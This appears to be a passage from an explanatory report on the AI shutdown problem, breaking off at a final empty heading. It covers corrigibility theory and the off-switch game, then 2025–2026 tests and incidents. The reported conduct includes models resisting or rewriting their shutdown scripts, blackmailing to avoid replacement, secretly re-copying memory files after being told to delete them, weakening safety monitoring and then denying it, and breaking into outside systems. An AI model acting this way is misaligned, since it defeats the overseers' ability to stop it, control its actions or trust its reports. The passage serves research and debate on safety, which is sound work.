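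Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In many models of decision-making, shutdown is a state that an agent can never leave, so it closes off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that only a very particular set of rewards makes such a state the best one. Suppose a patient agent could settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is being off, and rewards were assigned to the states at random. Being off would be the best state only one time in 100. But developers don't choose goals at random, so goals that favour shutdown may be common among those they would choose, even though they are rare among all possible goals.

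### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They listed four minimum conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
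- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, including when it changes itself or builds new agents.

An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to fail all four, because if its programmers change that goal, it will achieve less of what it now aims at. This holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove the reason, because the agent would still gain by misleading people in ways the penalty's definition missed. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

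Researchers have studied the shutdown button as a simple test case. Suppose an agent expects to get 10 from carrying on with its work. If it gets 4 for shutting down when someone presses the button, it will comply, but it will also gain by making sure nobody presses the button. If it gets 15, it will gain by making someone press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery and has more to lose from shutdown.

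Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the 2013 race model, had proposed a way round this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so he wanted one that didn't care. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the payoff for shutdown adjusts automatically. Let *N* be how well the agent does at its normal task and *S* how well it does at shutting down. After taking action *a*, it gets *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

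*f*(*a*) = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses).

Whatever it does, the agent now expects the same payoff whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. It will shut down on command, and it won't give up any payoff to change the chance that someone presses it. Until someone does, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press the button.

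This belief causes trouble when the agent builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software for construction vehicles. The project is worth 10 to it if the vehicles ignore the button, and 9 if it takes the time to make them stop safely. Because the payoff after a press matches the payoff without one, the agent expects 10 from vehicles that ignore the button, even if somebody presses it. It therefore leaves out the safety feature, however much damage runaway vehicles would do. Pressing the button would then stop the agent but not its vehicles. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) does not count this as a successful shutdown, because it requires any agents the system created to shut down too.

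Indifference also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected payoff without a press would rise to 10, and the adjustment would raise the payoff after a press to match. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands. A more powerful agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

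Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the vehicles, because the fault comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They also noted that shutdown is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a job. Stopping a crane instantly could endanger people nearby, while taking down a half-finished building would require part of the agent to keep running for days.

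Later work has not removed the basic conflict. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that an agent that maximises its total reward over time has a reason to resist shutdown, because it earns no reward once it is off. It also has a reason to rewire its own reward signal if it can.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown an AI's final goal and having it do useful work to earn it. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. But it might threaten or manipulate people into switching it off sooner. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. That seems most plausible while useful work is the easiest way for the AI to get shut down, but a very capable AI might find it easier to frighten people.

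### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, tried to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has thought of an action and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which value is correct but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

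| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

If the human never errs, deferring is worth 8, twice as much as acting at once. The human blocks the action only when it would do harm, so the robot loses nothing by leaving the switch alone. Deferring remains the best choice as long as 8 − 12*e* is greater than 4, that is, when *e* is below one third.

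The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is 99% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a human with error rate *e* is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only if *e* is below about 2%. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring is worth 10(1 − *e*), so it acts at once if *e* is above zero.

People would sometimes want the robot to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can judge what to do fairly well, unlike the toddler, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. An AI system that treated its adult operators like the toddler would be much more worrying.

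Designers can't solve this just by making the robot very unsure of itself, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

### When the robot stops deferring

The game assumes that the programmers have described the robot's uncertainty correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases where mistakes in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the programmers accidentally leave out every way an action could be harmful, the robot will be certain that the action is good and will treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error.

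Soares and colleagues had described a similar mistake. An AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, and it will collect evidence to find out. But it will still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them, because it is not uncertain about the goal itself. Carey wanted systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that the programmers got one small, verified part of the software right.

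The philosopher Sven Neth gave two further reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the human's decision, but an agent might not value learning. Unless it follows particular rules of choice, it may prefer to avoid information even when that information is free. Even an agent that does value learning may doubt that people's decisions will show it what they really want.

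The human's advantage in the game is knowing something the robot doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. A robot that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer. This is a problem for supervising an agent that reads thousands of documents while its operator reads a summary. Giving the human more information, or the robot less, can even make the robot less willing to defer.

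Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another gap. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

The game therefore supports only the conclusion that an AI system can have a good reason to accept shutdown if it serves people's interests, is suitably unsure what those interests are, and expects people to judge better than it can. A developer would need evidence for all three conditions before relying on the result, and the third may become less true as systems improve.

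### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked more generally which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice changes only the chance of a press and has no other effect on what happens afterwards. The first theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
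| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available |
| Backward induction | It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but does not mind the tampering itself |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind when one becomes likelier at the expense of the other |
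| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to have a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the chance of a press is 10% if it interferes, 50% if it leaves the button alone and 90% if it encourages a press. The expected values of these choices are 9.4, 7 and 4.6, so it interferes.

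An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are hard to find. The theorem keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer to discover more of them in a run of any given length. If it can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

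Thornley's third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes sacrifice a lot to tamper with the off switch, so the time and effort involved won't always deter them. For example, a fact-finding agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Developers want patient agents because most useful projects take time to produce results.

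The theorems show that a developer who wants to be sure an AI system won't resist shutdown has to build an agent that breaks at least one of the assumptions. They don't predict that every system will resist. Thornley found no assumption that a developer could clearly give up while keeping the agent both useful and safe to switch off. An agent that never looked one step ahead, for instance, would hardly be useful, though completeness looked like a more promising assumption to drop.

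### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a run that yields five facts to one that yields four if both end at the same time, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. If it can choose the length directly, it chooses at random, and then does as well as it can in the time it has.

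Thornley's agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, but this differs from Armstrong's indifference. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, adding one fact to the long run will make the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so small improvements would not give it a reason to stay on.

Most real choices change the chance of a long run but don't determine whether it happens. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, his agent will ignore those chances when it compares its options. Suppose it would produce 4 units of work in a short run and 10 in a long one. It could spend effort hiding its off switch, which would lower these figures to 3 and 9 but raise the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. An ordinary agent would hide the switch, because its average output would rise from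 7 to 8.4. Thornley's agent would add the short-run and long-run outputs for each option, compare 14 with 12, and leave the switch alone. It behaves rather like a person who is certain they cannot change when they will die.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn this pattern. An agent moves around a grid of 9 to 25 squares, collecting coins until its time runs out. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2, or it can press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and takes the best coin it can reach either way.

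To train this behaviour, Cullen and colleagues had the agent play each grid 32 times in a row and paid it less for repeating the same length of run. They divided the value of each coin by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, then multiplied the result by

0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length, and *k* is the number of possible lengths. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice on the second run has its reward multiplied by about 0.95, and one that switches has it multiplied by about 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability.

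The agents learned through two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and were then tested on 200 grids they had not seen in training.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random that choice is, and with two lengths an even split scores 1. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score roughly 0.75, so these agents were far from perfectly neutral, but the ordinary ones showed no neutrality. Surprisingly, the new agents were also more useful on the test grids, though the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents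 from memorising the training grids.

The experiment shows that a learning agent can acquire the unusual preferences the theory calls for and apply them in new grids. It provides much weaker evidence about an agent that could deceive its operators, since these agents could only step on a square. The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that similar training roughly halved the average probability that two small language models would give something up to delay shutdown.

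The fourth condition for corrigibility requires, among other things, that an agent build only other agents that shut down. The method doesn't guarantee this. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes the point but argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would probably have to run a new training process, which people could watch for. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing in order to run longer.

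### Would it resist even if the result was a catastrophe?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these arguments support fears of human extinction. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he accepts that some AI systems may resist shutdown in some situations. But to support those fears, the arguments would have to show that a system would resist even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe and people had asked it to stop.

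Instrumental convergence alone does not show that an AI system would resist shutdown to the point of catastrophe. Staying on may help an agent fetch coffee but conflict with its other goals, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have, including most of those that involve serving people. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance must say what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

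Thorstad is right that the coffee argument alone can't establish a risk of extinction. But an agent can cause a catastrophe without expecting one. People most need an off switch when a system has made a mistake it hasn't noticed. Such an agent may care a great deal about avoiding disaster and still see no reason to stop. Resistance also matters well below Thorstad's threshold. An agent that kept breaking into hospitals after its developer tried to stop it would be a serious problem even if it never endangered humanity.

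In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar supplied one of the missing premises with a theorem about the goals that agents learn in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave perfectly in the situations it met during training. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never seen. Any reward function that favours shutdown can be altered by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another state to which the agent can keep returning. The new function fits the training equally well, and it favours staying on if the agent is patient enough. The more states there are available for the swap, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown.

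Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds another person's pet albino snake unattended. A person who has learned not to steal will leave it there, even if they have never seen an albino snake. Modern AI models also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop might also honour them in unfamiliar settings.

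This is a strong objection to the theorem. But an agent can also generalise the wrong lesson from its training. If it has spent most of that training finishing tasks despite obstacles, it might treat a shutdown request as one more obstacle. Thorstad agrees that having little experience of shutdown requests in training could be worrying, and that adding more could improve safety. Finding out how models generalise takes experiments, and a theorem that treats all possibilities as equally likely can't replace them.

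### What an agent can learn from a request to stop

Thorstad's main criticism of Thornley's first theorem is that it doesn't include a request for the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers, partly because the request is evidence that something is wrong.

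Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000, and is otherwise worth 10. Carrying on is worth about 9, compared with 0 for shutting down. Suppose also that people would send a shutdown request in 90% of cases where a disaster was coming, and in 1% of other cases. When a request arrives, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to about 8%. Carrying on is now worth about −73, so the agent stops.

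However, companies also switch systems off to install updates or save money. If people send a shutdown request in 20% of the harmless cases, a request should raise the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to only about 0.4%. Carrying on is still worth more than 5, so an agent that cared only about these outcomes would ignore the request. An emergency signal that staff never used for routine work would be stronger evidence of danger. The agent would still have to believe the signal and care about the disaster, and Carey's examples show how a programming mistake can prevent that.

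Thorstad adds that an agent might respect people's wishes for their own sake. Such an agent would dislike tampering with the button after a request, which would violate Thornley's third assumption. Thornley considered training agents to have this dislike but doubted that a developer could rely on it. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button may not learn to avoid other kinds of tampering, such as using misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons or help from other agents. Its dislike might also hold in training but give way when it meets an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

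Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific dislike only if their agents were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but isn't going to eat him. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and have a much better idea of what a disobedient dog will do than of what a disobedient AI agent will do.

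Thorstad and Thornley disagree partly about who has to prove what. Thorstad wants evidence that future agents would care so little about people, and it is reasonable to expect that from someone who claims that extinction is likely. Thornley wants assurance that they would care enough, which is a fair demand to make of a developer whose safety plan depends on the off switch.

### The price of an agent that accepts shutdown

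Thorstad also objects that some remedies make agents worse at their work. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral one is equally likely to collect 2 or 4, for an average of 3. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still choose at random and collect 501 on average instead of 1,000. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

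He compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes, reasoning that they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. The tax dodger forgets that paying affects the chance of jail, and the agent ignores that pressing the button affects how much time it has to work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful when they don't fully control how long they run. They take the chances of a short or long run as given and plan for both, much as people save for retirement without knowing when they will die. On this view, neutrality mainly limits work that requires an agent to extend its own run, and its operators could often extend the run instead. For example, if a flat battery counted as the end of its run, a warehouse robot might not stop work to recharge, but somebody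 else could plug it in. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how much useful work such agents would do overall.

They also recognise that training an agent to be reliably neutral could be as hard as training it to share human preferences, which would make neutrality a poor backup. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train, because trainers can see exactly how long an agent chose to run but often can't tell whether it meant well. Nobody has yet compared the two in capable agents.

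Thornley warns that if researchers can make agents safe to switch off only by making them less useful, developers may choose to build the more useful ones. Even a modest loss of performance could matter commercially, so competition could discourage this safeguard, as it can other costly ones.

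## What have tests and incidents shown about AI systems and shutdown?

Researchers have tested how often AI models resist shutdown, and in 2026 developers published accounts of agents that misbehaved on real computers. This evidence includes three kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. An agent may interfere with its own shutdown, it may pursue its task recklessly but stop when told to, or it may do harm that nobody notices. Only interference with shutdown directly contradicts the claim that people can just unplug a misbehaving system, but an off switch doesn't help against unnoticed harm, because nobody thinks to use it.

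### The maths test of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the experiment, a model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Newer models have since replaced all three.

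The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 resisted in none of its runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 resisted in 72%. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work, the rate fell only to 67%. It dropped to 2% once they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. That doesn't explain Grok 4's 67%, since by then the instructions specifically covered the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown.

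### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe a similar test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown meant failing the task. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Even a quick look at the files first counted as noncompliance. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

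| What the model had to go on | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown notice only after it had finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. If the models had been trying to survive, the warning about replacement should have made them resist more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instruction mattered more. They saw a risk of accidents but little evidence of a model pursuing its own aims.

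Even with a perfect score over 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda expected that resistance might return if the set-up changed. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without any instruction, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, but it makes the test a poor guide to what a model would do if it took the threat seriously.

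Palisade also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. A developer who relies on an instruction to keep an agent obedient is therefore relying on its exact phrasing, and may not find out which phrasing fails until an agent ignores it.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were trying to finish their work, not to survive for its own sake, but people dispute how reassuring that is. In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one critic pointed out that an agent which avoids shutdown in order to finish a task is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, like the robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the reason to resist but doesn't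 remove it. A defender of the results replied that the models had reasoned only about the task in front of them, which is little evidence of whether training gives them a general tendency to try to stay on.

Both readings fit the data, but they predict different behaviour from agents that work for weeks on a loosely described project, where nobody can write an instruction for every conflict in advance. The critic would expect more resistance to shutdown there, and a ten-minute maths test can't show which reading is right.

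### The blackmail test

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company and instructed them to serve American interests. Each model read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive would replace the model that same day with one that had the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Seven other models did so in 51% to 95% of runs. Among the remaining four, GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%, Qwen3-235B in 9% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick rose to 12% after Anthropic made a small addition to its instructions.

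Anthropic had deliberately made blackmail look like the only option that would work. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over the executive's job would do the same. Anthropic said that the models tended to choose ethical methods when they had any, and that it knew of no such blackmail outside a test. The 96% rate shows that safety training at the time often failed when a model could avoid replacement only by doing harm. It doesn't predict how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss.

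In variations on the test with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. But some models still did when Anthropic gave them no goal to defend and described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. A wish to finish the job explains the maths test well, but it doesn't explain this result. The models may have been imitating how people behave, in fiction or in life. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers who found models protecting other models from shutdown suggested that the models might be copying how humans protect loved ones or strangers. Even if a model made a threat only in imitation of people, the threat would still be dangerous if the model could carry it out.

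Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the same test. Anthropic traced the original problem mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of a model using tools. In its experiments, training a model on good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests cut its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the model's ethical reasoning cut it to 3%, as did a much smaller set of examples in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Those examples look nothing like the test, so the improvement they produced is less likely to be memorisation.

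But some of the 0% results may depend partly on the model recognizing that it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the internal activity Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognize a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations similar to the test, and Anthropic says that it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so the 7% figure may not apply to those later models.

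### Asking 2026 models to stop

Thorstad gives three more reasons not to generalise from the maths test. No model was about to cause serious harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear. The second reason is now somewhat weaker, because other researchers have tested newer models on different tasks.

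The largest of these studies, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), collected 63,000 responses from seven models. It inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents doing software work and tracked what the model did next. The request had six wordings, from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The study counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, asked for a delay or kept working.

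The first three columns of figures give the share of stop requests each model failed to follow. The last column shows how many of 32 fake stop requests it obeyed.

| Model | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions | Command-line tasks, no way to check the request | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
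| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The fake requests were text the researchers had planted in files the agent read while working. An agent should ignore these, since otherwise anyone who can get it to read a file can switch it off. Without a way to check who is asking, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for strangers too. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also 23% of the genuine ones. With the signature check, it ignored none of the genuine ones. Much of the apparent resistance was therefore reasonable suspicion, and developers can remove much of it by giving agents a way to recognise their operators.

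Letting models confirm that a shutdown request is genuine does not eliminate non-compliance. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses, or a little under 1% of all requests, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often explained that they had work to finish. Kimi K3 treated one order to stop as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without a signature check, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the non-compliant responses, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of them.

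Models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so Biyani and colleagues checked how obvious their tests were. They asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 or more for the standard software tasks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Transcripts of ordinary use averaged about the same as the developers' sessions, which makes the low rates in those sessions more believable.

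These rates are far below the 88% to 95% from 2025, but the tests differ too much to measure progress by comparing them. Biyani and colleagues tested whether an agent agrees to stop after it receives a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would pass. A developer also doesn't need the agent's agreement, since staff can end its process or cut off the model. Compliance matters most when staff want an agent to stop cleanly in the middle of a delicate job, or when they can't reach the machine it runs on.

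### When the agent can reach its own switch

Agents do worse in shutdown tests when they can alter the software meant to shut them down. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned but did not review, found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% with additional guardrails. DeepSeek publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model without the guardrails. However, Concordia AI also found that the model often recognised that it was being tested, and warned readers to interpret the shutdown results carefully.

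Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in 2% to 2.56% when it was told to allow the shutdown. In some runs it also ended other agents' processes to get more memory. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group still found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions.

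Fangcun AI's figures follow the same pattern as Palisade's a year earlier. In both, an explicit instruction prevents most of the resistance but not all of it. At a 2% rate, an operator who shut down 1,000 such agents at once could expect about 20 disabled scripts. It would be safer to keep the switch on a separate system that the agent can't change, which works as long as the agent stays inside the environment its developer has set aside for it.

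An agent can also try to outlast a shutdown without disabling the off switch. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began winding up the agent's work, the agent copied its memory files to a public website. Told to remove the copy, it took down the visible one and secretly made another. The files held the agent's notes, not the model's weights, so they could not run by themselves, but a later agent could have used them to continue from where it stopped.

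Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for bad behaviour and do not report how often this case occurred, so it shows only that such behaviour can happen. But the same model followed almost every stop request in the software tests and obeyed most of the fake ones. A model's score on one kind of shutdown test is evidently a weak guide to how it will act in another.

### What happened outside the tests

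The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed on 21 July 2026, did the most to start the public argument. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking ability. They pursued the task recklessly, but Axios does not mention them trying to avoid shutdown or anyone trying and failing to switch them off.

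OpenAI did not notice the problem in time to prevent the breach. The company says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier. If that is right, there were signs to find, and staff would have had ample time to stop the agents, which depended on a model on OpenAI's own servers. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so the company did use an off switch, but only after the damage was done.

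Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

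Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The people who set up the tests share the blame, since they had given the models false information. The models behaved badly because they thought they were in a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well for that reason.

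In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". Being able to shut a system down quickly doesn't help while its mistake remains undetected.

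On 20 October, OpenAI described behaviour closer to resistance. In two recent cases, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Neither agent had disabled an off switch, but staff rely on monitoring to decide when to use one, so an agent that weakens it can delay its own shutdown without intending to.

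In one incident, an internal OpenAI model working as a research assistant read in a staff conversation that a system update would shut it down. According to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, it considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

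A conscientious human assistant might have done the same, and the agent told a person what was coming. The OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, but he warned that other misaligned behaviour could be more serious in a model that considers and prepares for its shutdown. The researcher who supplied the key gave the agent the means to continue, perhaps without thinking of this as a decision about shutdown.

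### Failures that nobody sees

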